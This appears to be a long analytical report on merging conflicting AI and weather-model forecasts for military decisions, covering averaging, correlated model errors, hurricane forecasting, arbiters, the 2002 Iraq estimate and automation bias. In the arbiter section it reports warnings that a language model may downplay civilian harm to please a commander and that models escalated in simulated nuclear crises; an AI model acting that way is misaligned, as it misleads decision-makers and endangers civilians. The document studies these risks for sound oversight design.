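The median does not depend on how far the outer forecasts are from the middle one. If the third model had given 0.99, the median would still be 0.15. This is sensible if a forecast far from the others is usually the result of a fault, but dangerous if it comes from the only model that has detected the storm.

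The average is exactly right if one of the three models is correct and each is equally likely to be that one. It also has a mathematical advantage, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, take from a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. If the outcome is 1 for bad weather and 0 for good, then

(average − outcome)² = mean of (forecast − outcome)² − mean of (forecast − average)²

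The last term measures how much the models disagree, and for the landing it is 0.032. If the weather is good, the three models' squared errors average 0.094 and the merged forecast's is 0.062. If it is bad, the figures are 0.594 and 0.562. The merged forecast's error is therefore 0.032 below the models' average in either case. The merged forecast may still do worse than the best model, but nobody knows beforehand which model that will be. A single faulty model can also control the merged forecast. A model stuck at 1.0 would cancel every landing, because the merged forecast could never fall below 0.33.

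Averaging the log-odds means converting each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), averaging the results and converting back. This gives forecasts near 0 or 1 more influence than a plain average does. If the first model gave 0.001 instead of 0.10, the log-odds average would drop from 0.21 to 0.05, while the plain average would drop only from 0.25 to 0.22. Log-odds averaging therefore suits models whose near-certain forecasts have proved reliable.

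Weighting by past accuracy needs a record of cases that all the models have forecast. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this weighting on 70 language-model forecasters. They paired models that were each less accurate than the best model in their group, learned the weights on about half of the questions and scored the pairs on the rest. With learned weights, 28% of the 1,121 pairs matched or beat the best model, compared with 6% with a plain average. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model brought little gain.

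Each group in that study had over 1,000 shared questions, so the weights were based on about 500 questions or more. Few headquarters will have a record that long for the events that matter. In the landing, if the first two models share the remaining weight equally, the order changes from "go" to "cancel" once the third model's weight passes 20%. Twenty past forecasts are too few to determine whether that weight should be 15% or 25%, so equal weights are safer until the record is long.

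On most questions the choice between the average and the median hardly matters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a forecasting system built on language models, merged ten runs of that system and found that the average, the median and an average that leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts scored about the same. But all ten runs came from one system, and a score over many questions is weak evidence about the rare case in which one model is far from the rest and the threshold is between them. For an irreversible decision with a low threshold, the average is the better default because a lone warning always raises it. The headquarters then needs a separate check for stuck or broken models.

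### When to push the average away from 50%

Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious, and many forecasters correct this by moving the average closer to 0 or 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two causes. One is random error. A forecaster who should say 95% can err a long way down but only slightly up, so errors pull the average towards 50%. The other is that each forecaster stays closer to 50% because they know they have only part of the evidence, although the group may have much more.

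The second cause is easiest to see with enemy columns at the bridge. Under the updating rule (crossings + 1) / (columns + 2), a model with data on one column, which tried to cross, gives the next column a 67% chance of trying. Suppose two models each have data on one such column. If the columns are different, the combined evidence is two crossings out of two, and the right forecast is 75%, higher than the 67% average. If both models have data on the same column, the 67% average is right. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) makes the first half of this argument with coin tosses.

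Shared evidence can even make the average too extreme. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give an example about loan defaults that applies equally to columns. Two models have each seen two columns, one of which they both saw. Both of the first model's columns tried to cross, so it gives 75%. The second model saw the shared column try to cross but not the other, so it gives 50%. Together they have seen three columns, two of which tried to cross, so the right answer is 60%. The average is 62.5% because it counts the shared column's attempt twice.

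Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that corrections to a combined forecast should move it away from the base rate, which is often not 50%. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast is 30%, the forecasters have found evidence for rain, so the correction should raise the 30%.

This could reverse the order in the landing. The AIA Forecaster multiplies the log-odds of its merged forecast by √3 (about 1.73), which pushes it away from 50% and improved its Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. The same push applied from different starting points gives very different results for the commander:

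| Base rate of bad weather | The average of 0.25 becomes | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | Go |
| 30% | 0.22 | Cancel |
| 10% | 0.43 | Cancel |

A headquarters should move the average further from the base rate only if the models draw on largely separate evidence, or if a log of past merged forecasts shows that they were too close to the base rate. It needs that log anyway, because testing each model separately is not enough. Satopää and Ungar show that averaging two or more different calibrated forecasts always produces a forecast that is not calibrated. If the headquarters has no log, it should leave the 0.25 unchanged, because the three weather models all start from the same observations.

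### How often models make the same mistake

Three forecasts are worth less than three if the models tend to be wrong on the same days. Suppose every model's errors have the same variance *v*, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* forecasts then has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* fully independent forecasts would have a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

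*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three models with an *r* of 0.5 have an effective number of 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5. Buying more models of the same kind soon adds little. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so with an *r* of 0.5 a hundred models would count as fewer than two.

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Replacing the models with more accurate ones may therefore leave a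 headquarters with fewer independent forecasts.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, an even higher figure. A majority vote of 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model got 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

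*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the formula to measure the loss in nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of similar accuracy. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the "errors" were defensible readings, but that explains only part of the gap.

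These tests all had a fixed set of answers. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 questions about world events, which would make the three equivalent to 1.2 independent models. Spiro puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always stayed near 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any belief about the world.

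An *r* of 0.5 is thus a reasonable guess for a headquarters that has not measured its own models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports an *r* of 0.52 for five models on a quite different task.

The practical remedy is to choose models for their differences as well as their accuracy. Aitchison and colleagues searched for the best combination of forecasts from five models on 113 questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out lowered the combined score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The sample is small and the exact figures are uncertain. Giving models different evidence may also help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*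 describes work in which models given different shares of the evidence revised their views more substantially, and followed one another less, than models given the same material.

The formula treats every pair of models as equally similar, which can mislead. Suppose the first two weather models in the landing are versions of the same program. If they are counted as one forecast of 0.125, averaging that with 0.50 gives 0.31, and the apparent majority for going disappears.

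The measured correlation also reflects only errors in the test cases. If it was measured on ordinary days, it may be far too low for a day when every model fails to predict the same storm, as all three teams did for 19 June 1944.

### How people react to several forecasts

When a system displays three forecasts side by side, readers have to combine them themselves, and they combine words differently from numbers. *Combining Probability Forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2022) reports eight studies with 7,334 people. When two advisers both gave an event a 60% chance, people typically settled on about 60%, but when both called it "likely", people were more inclined to conclude that it was "very likely". *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) reports the same pattern for low probabilities, where two forecasts of "rather unlikely" moved people towards "quite unlikely". According to Chicago Booth's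 *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, the researchers tested several explanations and found no strong evidence for any.

This could be a serious error for the landing. Suppose two models each give a 25% chance of bad weather, and the display translates both into the American term "unlikely" (20–45%). The commander may conclude that bad weather is "very unlikely" (5–20%), which is below the threshold, so the fleet sails when it should stay in port. The models may have no separate evidence to justify the extra confidence.

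People can allow for shared evidence if it is obvious. Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, asked 241 people to estimate a tennis pair's chances from two scouts' forecasts. The scouts had either each watched a different player or both watched both players. People became more certain when the scouts had watched different players, whether the forecasts were in words or numbers. Earlier studies had mostly found that people ignore such differences, but those studies made them less obvious. A display should therefore state which models use the same data next to their forecasts.

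People also dislike disagreement between sources. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found that people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed to two precise ones that conflicted, even when the information was equivalent. They considered the conflicting sources less credible. When the possible outcome was bad, however, preferences were split almost evenly. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* compared a gamble for which one source gave a probability of 25% and another gave 75% with a gamble that had a stated range of 25–75%. People strongly avoided the conflicting gamble when choosing between the two, but treated them alike when weighing each against a smaller certain payment.

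Asking officers which display they prefer could be misleading. They may well favour "10% to 50%" over three separate figures, but the range hides the fact that two of the three models are near the bottom, and it doesn't show the staff which model's reasoning to question.

The experiment closest to a commander's problem suggests that disagreement harms trust less than these preferences imply. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* (Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, 2021), 349 psychology students advised schools whether to close for snow. They were to recommend closing if they expected six inches or more. Each time, they saw two forecasts that either matched or differed by two inches. When the forecasts differed, one was above six inches and the other below. Students lost 2 points for closing and 6 for staying open in heavy snow.

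Disagreement between the two forecasters did not significantly reduce students' trust in them, but a wrong forecast reduced it from 3.5 to 2.4 on a six-point scale. After a wrong forecast, students trusted the forecaster slightly more if the other one had disagreed with it. When the forecasts disagreed, students used both to make their own estimate, took the disagreement as a sign of greater uncertainty, and decided more cautiously.

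The students had only course credit and a little cash at stake, and they learned the result after every decision, which a commander seldom does. They could also easily identify the safe choice, which was to close a school, but a commander can't assume that cancelling a landing is safe. The study is still good evidence that honest disagreement need not discredit a forecaster.

### One figure or all of them

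A single merged figure has strong advantages just before the deadline. Testers can check its calibration, and the commander can compare it directly with the threshold. With three separate forecasts, a commander who wants to attack may be tempted to rely on the 0.10 and forget the 0.50. A person under pressure is also unlikely to work out that two of the models are near-copies, but software can account for this every time.

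But the same 0.25 can require different orders, depending on what produced it. If all three models give 0.25 and no useful information is due, the commander should cancel now, at a loss of 20. Suppose instead that the forecasts are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50 because the third model expects a storm to reach the Channel before noon and the other two do not. A weather ship's report at 0400 will settle the matter, and the fleet can still turn back then at a loss of 30. With equal weights, there is a one-in-three chance that the third model is right, in which case the commander cancels late and loses 30. Otherwise the chance of bad weather is about 0.125, and the landing goes ahead with an expected loss of 12.5. The expected loss from waiting is

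⅓ × 30 + ⅔ × 12.5 = 18.3

so waiting is better than cancelling now.

A workable rule is to report the merged figure always, and to add the disagreement when the forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold. Below the 25% and the threshold, the display should then give the reason for the split and what would resolve it:

The three models give 10%, 15% and 50%. The third forecasts the storm before noon. The first two, which use the same satellite data, forecast it in the evening.

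The weather ship's report at 0400 should show which is right. The fleet can turn back until 0500."

The AIA Forecaster provides some evidence that investigating why forecasts disagree works better than choosing among them. In tests, a language model reviewed ten conflicting forecasts in several ways. When it picked the forecast it considered best, its Brier score was 0.119 (lower is better), barely ahead of the 0.120 from taking one at random. When it identified the points of disagreement and searched for evidence on them, it scored 0.1125. This version replaced the average forecast only when it was highly confident that the new evidence justified the change. The gain is modest, and in war a search may not find the missing evidence.

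The rule needs adjusting for large ensembles. If each of ten models had an independent 10% chance of falling on the other side of the threshold, at least one would trigger a warning 65% of the time, and the commander would soon stop reading the warnings. With many models, the system could instead report a split only when removing one model, or one group of near-copies, would move the merged figure across the threshold. In the landing, removing the third model lowers the average from 0.25 to 0.125, so the commander would still see the warning.

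Staff should be able to see all the forecasts even when the commander sees only the merged one. Forecasts of 0.25 and 0.95 both favour cancelling, but a gap that wide may mean one of the models is broken. Another unit may also be relying on the same merged figure with a threshold of 0.60, in which case the two forecasts would support different decisions. When the models agree, the staff display should list the data and assumptions they share.

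## Who decides between conflicting models

In the invented landing, three models put the chance of bad weather at 10%, 15% and 50%. The average is 25%, so with a threshold of 20% the commander should cancel. An hour before the deadline, a staff meteorologist notices that the third model started from a ship's pressure reading that looks wrong. Without that model the average is 12.5% and the landing should go ahead, so somebody has to decide whether to include the third model.

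The **arbiter** is the person, body or rule that turns conflicting forecasts into the advice the commander receives. A good arbiter meets the deadline, has a record of accuracy and doesn't depend on people who want a particular answer, and someone must be accountable for the result.

### Six possible arbiters

| Arbiter | Speed | Proven accuracy | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
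| Presenter who merges specialists' views | Hours | Too few cases to judge | Open to pressure from staff and old colleagues | One named person |
| Specialist who weighs the models | About three hours for a hurricane | Thousands of scored hurricane forecasts | Good, unless the specialist runs one of the models | One named person |
| Fixed formula | Seconds | Easy to test where records exist | Good, if chosen before the forecasts arrive | Nobody, unless an officer owns the formula |
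| Further AI model | Seconds or minutes | Small gains in tests | May favour the answer its users want | Unclear |
| Body that records dissent | Days or weeks | Mixed | Members may defend their own agencies | Spread over many people |
| Commander | No extra step, but uses the commander's time | Seldom recorded | Poor if the commander wants to attack | Clearest of all |

A presenter can hide a disagreement, as James Stagg did before D-Day, because the commander hears only the merged version.

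An AI arbiter may favour the answer a commander wants. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a language model may play down expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. They also cite simulated nuclear crises in which leading models tended to escalate when time was short. An AI arbiter may also share the errors of the models it judges. In the AIA Forecaster tests, a language model that picked the best of ten forecasts barely beat a random choice.

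The commander sets the threshold but should not also pick the forecast, because a commander who wants to sail has a motive to believe the 10% forecast.

The specialist and the formula have by far the longest records, because American hurricane forecasters have used both side by side for years.

### How hurricane specialists use their models

Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center forecast a storm's position and wind strength every six hours, and have about three hours to prepare each forecast. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains that some models take longer than that. The main American model's noon run finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the noon forecast goes out. Software therefore adjusts the 6 a.m. run so that its prediction for noon matches the storm's observed position and strength. A headquarters that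 merges models would often face the same problem, and its display should show how old each model's run is.

The specialists also get "consensus aids", formulas that combine several models. One, TVCA, is a plain average. Another, HCCA, weights the models by past performance and corrects their known biases. The specialists can follow, adjust or ignore an aid.

The National Hurricane Center began using AI models in operations in late June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The best known, from Google DeepMind, learned from decades of past weather, whereas conventional models solve the equations of the atmosphere. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the two approaches make different types of errors, which makes them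 useful together. They are not fully independent, because DeepMind's model takes its starting picture of the atmosphere from a conventional European system, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A mistake in that picture would therefore affect both.

### DeepMind's model against the official forecast

In September 2026 Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at a Florida television station, compared the season's forecasts in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The data came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, and covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecast, by as much as 30% five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate on wind strength, and HCCA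 was more accurate than either.

The Atlantic contributed little to this result. Its only hurricane of the year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), was Isaias, which came in October. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that DeepMind's model also did very well on Isaias.

The Center scores its own forecasts the following spring, so its latest full results are for 2025. They show how far each forecast was from the storm's actual position, on average, in nautical miles:

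| | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 31 | 49 | 81 | 114 | 169 |
| DeepMind | 26 | 41 | 67 | 112 | 173 |
| Weighted formula (HCCA) | 31 | 53 | 87 | 118 | 162 |
| Plain average (TVCA) | 36 | 60 | 99 | 140 | 190 |
| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 27 | 41 | 53 | 78 | 112 |
| DeepMind | 28 | 39 | 45 | 57 | 87 |
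| Weighted formula (HCCA) | 26 | 43 | 57 | 82 | 121 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official ones from one to three days ahead, but slightly larger at five days. In the eastern Pacific they were 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five. The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same storms, so luck may have affected them considerably. Official forecasts of wind strength were about as accurate as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and more accurate at every range in the eastern Pacific.

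Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The Center's figures are better evidence because Google DeepMind built the model it is assessing. Those figures also show a large improvement over most older models.

The Center describes these results in terms that somewhat favor its own forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecast at up to three days, but "slightly" understates a margin of 18%. Hogsett says that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. That may well have been true earlier, since *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reports that the official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every range in 2024. It was not true of storm tracks in 2025. Any arbiter that evaluates its own work will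 be tempted to describe it favorably. The Center at least publishes the numbers, so outsiders can correct the description.

### What the specialists added

The specialists added little to the formulas' average accuracy. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as the best consensus aids. In 2025 alone, the official forecasts beat HCCA, a consensus aid, by up to 7% at most ranges, but that may not be due to better judgment. The specialists could look at DeepMind's model that year, but the Center added it to some of the formulas only in 2026.

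They would have done even better on most tracks by copying DeepMind, but nobody could know that in advance because the model was in its first season. The European weather centre's AI model, also new in 2025, was very good at predicting storms' paths but had no skill in predicting their strength. Local 10 blames coarse training data, which made the model weaken hurricanes too quickly. (In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the previous year's storms.) An arbiter therefore has to judge a model separately for each quantity it predicts.

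By 2026 the specialists had a season of results, yet the official forecast still trailed by up to 30% at five days. Part of that gap is deliberate. A model may shift a storm's path and then shift it back six hours later, so the specialists move their forecast gradually until they are sure the change is real. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track errors were the lowest on average, but its forecasts jumped around. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 explains that the Center accepts some loss of accuracy because officials find a steady forecast easier to act on.

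Adjusting a forecast only partway in response to new data would be a bad habit in an arbiter who advises on an irreversible decision. Suppose new data raise the chance of bad weather from 10% to 25%, but a cautious arbiter moves halfway and reports 17.5%. The commander then sails on a figure that the arbiter doesn't believe. It would be better to report 25% and add that the models' forecasts have been changing sharply. Steadiness alone is no reason to employ a person, because software can also smooth a forecast.

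Specialists have been good at predicting when storms will suddenly strengthen, which models often miss. Among storms that strengthened rapidly between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts caught more cases than the models did and scored better on a measure that penalises false alarms. But DeepMind's model didn't exist for most of that period, and in 2025 it was the best model at predicting rapid strengthening two to three days ahead.

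Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in October 2025, is the strongest example in the specialists' favor. Five days before landfall, when it was a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots, they predicted 125 knots. It came ashore at 160 knots. *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a set of slides by Reinhart, one of the Center's specialists, shows that the official wind forecasts had smaller errors than every model up to four days ahead. DeepMind's model predicted the storm's path as accurately as the official forecast, or slightly better.

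A specialist, unlike a formula, can also collect missing evidence. When the models disagreed about the path of Hurricane Imelda, which was close to another hurricane, the Center had an aircraft fly around both storms in one flight for the first time, and the observations went into the models. Imelda's track errors were still among the year's largest.

People can also notice a model's faults. *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022) describes forecasters comparing a model's starting picture with satellite images to find places where it is wrong, as the meteorologist in the landing did. Most of the paper's writers are meteorologists with an obvious stake in the subject, but even they expect that forecasters will eventually alter the automated forecast only for high-impact events.

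How much of this applies to a headquarters depends on the question. The Center issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025, and its specialists soon learned how each had turned out. A headquarters could build a similar record for convoy arrivals, but not for an enemy general's intentions. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) borrows a distinction between "puzzles", which have a right answer that more data can help find, and "mysteries", which have no objectively correct solution. A storm's path is a puzzle, and enemy intent is often closer to a mystery. For such questions, Pfaff would test whether the people and software together notice when their picture of the situation is failing and revise it.

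The main argument for recording dissent is that when nobody has a track record on a question, no arbiter has earned the right to discard the other views.

### Dissent in the 2002 Iraq estimate

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, written in about three weeks. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered the evidence inadequate for that judgment and declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. Most agencies also thought that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the bureau and the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for something else.

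The bureau was right about the nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended it in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it. But the bureau did not dissent from the estimate's judgments about chemical and biological weapons, which were also wrong, so a reader who trusted the dissenters on everything would still have been misled.

Few readers seem to have seen all the objections. The bureau's main dissent was at the end of the summary, but its opinion that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" was in an annex near the back of the roughly 90-page estimate. President Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government. That July, White House officials told reporters that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read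 the whole estimate. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. The public version, released in October 2002, said only that "some" specialists doubted the purpose of the tubes and omitted the bureau's wider dissent.

Placing the disagreement more prominently might not have been enough. According to a 2006 article in National Journal, a one-page summary prepared for Bush did mention the disagreement about the tubes. If so, he was told of at least one objection and did not change course. He may have had other reasons for war that no finding about the tubes would have affected.

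The estimate preserved a correct minority view that a merged figure would have hidden, but it did much less to explain what that view implied. A busy reader could mistake the dispute over the tubes for a technical quarrel. A more useful dissent would have stated the consequence next to the main judgment: "If the State Department is right, there is no sign that Iraq is building a bomb, and so no nuclear deadline for acting."

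### Who answers for the advice

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Such software narrows the options before a person sees them, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways believe policymakers have paid it little attention because they assume it leaves human judgment intact.

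They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to make one designated person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. People would also have to review every AI-generated target at each stage, the systems would keep readable records of their reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

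The usual argument against a special rule for AI advice is that commanders already answer for the decision. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. The Pentagon's law of war manual places legal duties on people rather than on weapons, and the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles keep its personnel responsible for how they use AI. On this view, a special rule is unnecessary and might even do harm by giving the commander someone else to blame.

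The commander is responsible for the order, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for the advice. Suppose the landing fleet sails on an estimated 12.5% chance of a storm and meets one. The commander may not know that an officer removed the third model. Eisenhower was ready to take all the blame if D-Day failed, although nobody had told him how divided his forecasters were. Someone else can be responsible for the completeness of the advice without reducing the commander's responsibility for the order.

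A stronger objection to Rosen and Anderson-Samways is the workload. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If a review took ten minutes (an invented figure), reviewing each target once would take about 57 hours of work a day, or seven officers on eight-hour shifts. Four stages of review would take 28 officers. A large headquarters could provide them, but a brigade with a small staff and only a few minutes could not.

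### A division of labour

Before an operation, the commander should approve the formula that combines the models' outputs, the decision threshold, and the choice of an arbiter and a deputy. The arbiter should be a specialist who neither runs one of the models nor works for the officers who planned the operation. Normally the arbiter only relays the formula's result.

The arbiter may depart from the formula only with a written reason, which should name a fact that the formula doesn't take into account. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula may predict quite reliably that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. A doubtful pressure reading is a fact of this kind, and a feeling that the third model is too gloomy is not. The note could read:

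At 0340, Maj. Reyes excluded model 3 because reports from two nearby ships contradicted the pressure reading it started from. This lowered the estimated chance of bad weather from 25% to 12.5%, below the 20% threshold.

The commander should see this note, because the exclusion changes the order from "cancel" to "go". A departure that leaves the order unchanged can simply go into the log.

Major Reyes doesn't have to be certain that the reading is wrong. Let *q* be the probability that it is. If the reading is wrong, going ahead has an expected loss of 12.5, and if it is sound, 25. The expected loss from going ahead is therefore

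12.5*q* + 25(1 − *q*) = 25 − 12.5*q*

Cancelling loses 20, so going ahead is better whenever *q* is above 0.4. Reyes should state this probability too, since an officer who puts it at 30% should leave the third model in.

Other specialists should be able to enter a dissent that the arbiter cannot edit. If a dissent could change the commander's choice, the commander should see it next to the merged figure, with its consequence in plain words. Other dissents should stay on the staff display. When neither the formula nor the arbiter has a track record on a question, such as enemy intent, the arbiter should pass on the rival views and their consequences instead of merging them.

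The commander remains free to reject the advice. A commander who decides to sail when the estimate is 25% can give that order and record why, but should not be able to have the estimate changed to 15%. If only two minutes remain, there is no time for an arbiter, so the commander gets the formula's figure with any automatic warning that the models disagree.

### The case for leaving the arbiter out

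The best argument against this arrangement is that the arbiter's departures may do more harm than good. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with formulas', mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in at most 16% of the studies. The hurricane results also support this argument, since the specialists roughly matched the formulas and a single AI model then beat both on most tracks. Automatic checks could catch many faulty readings without giving anyone the power to overrule the result.

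Requiring a written reason for departing from the formula that decides between conflicting models is a weak safeguard. An officer under pressure to produce a "go" can nearly always find a plausible reason. The requirement could also discourage honest officers from departing from the formula just when it is failing, because they can blame it for a disaster only if they followed it.

For questions that recur often, such as storm tracks or convoy arrivals, this argument may well be right, and a headquarters should test it by logging the formula's figure beside the one the arbiter issued and scoring both later. If the arbiter's departures from the formula improve the advice 70% of the time, it would take roughly 40 of them, with known outcomes, to distinguish that reliably from chance. An arbiter whose departures don't help should lose the power to make them. The reviewers should also look for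 cases in which the arbiter knew of a fault and followed the formula anyway, because otherwise keeping quiet will always be the arbiter's safest course.

The argument is much weaker when the formula has no track record either. The 136 studies compared experts with testable formulas, but a headquarters facing its first contested river crossing has none. An arbiter there can at least question the inputs and ask for another drone pass while there is time.

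## Preventing overtrust and dismissal

Even when advice has passed every test, a commander can still fall into automation bias or algorithm aversion. A remedy for one error can easily cause the other, so anyone judging a remedy has to count four outcomes:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer follows it** | Correct use | Automation bias |
| **The officer rejects it** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

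### Why an acceptance rate shows nothing

A headquarters that records only how often officers accept a system's recommendations cannot tell how well they separate right ones from wrong ones. Suppose two officers each accept 80 of the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. One accepts 78 right recommendations and 2 wrong ones, and so makes 4 mistakes, counting both the wrong recommendations accepted and the right ones rejected. The other accepts 64 right and 16 wrong, the same result as accepting 80 at random would give on average, and makes 32 mistakes.

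The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. In the invented landing, an officer who follows a wrong "go" loses 100, when cancelling would have lost 20, so the mistake adds 80 to the loss. An officer who rejects a right "go" loses 20 unnecessarily. One wrong acceptance therefore does as much harm as four wrong rejections.

Cases in which the officer and the system agreed from the start should be counted separately, because they don't show whether the officer relied on the advice. A storm that follows a 10% forecast does not show that the forecast was wrong, so the fairest test is whether the information available at the time was enough to expose a fault, such as a pressure reading that conflicted with those from two nearby ships.

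*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes measuring misplaced trust by how much reward a team lost compared with the best possible decisions. Unlike a simple count of mistakes, this measure accounts for some mistakes being worse than others. But it depends on how decisions turn out, so a commander who sensibly landed despite a 10% risk of a storm would score worse if the storm came.

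### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues recorded what advice people received and whether it was right. In May 2025 they invited 529 West Point cadets from a compulsory international relations course to take a survey, and 236 completed it. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten more aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each.

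In each round the cadets gave an answer, usually received advice from a "team member", and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. The researchers randomly varied the type of adviser, the description and whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

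Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was labeled as well tested and in 4.6% when it was labeled as still in testing. For civilians the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group reacted very differently to the AI and the human analyst. The paper's summary tables give much higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, and the paper does not explain the gap. The contrast between the labels is therefore more useful than the exact rates.

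Switching can be right or wrong, so the researchers also looked at accuracy, using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%, but those percentages count the rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after allowing for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

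The paper also reports that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and it concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful. The paper says it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its total of 516 for cadets is close to the number of rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and advice in four-ninths of them, gives about 524). The 44.4% therefore probably includes many cadets who were right, learned that the AI agreed and kept their answer. Even without this problem, as the paper acknowledges, a cadet who doesn't switch may simply be confident in the first answer.

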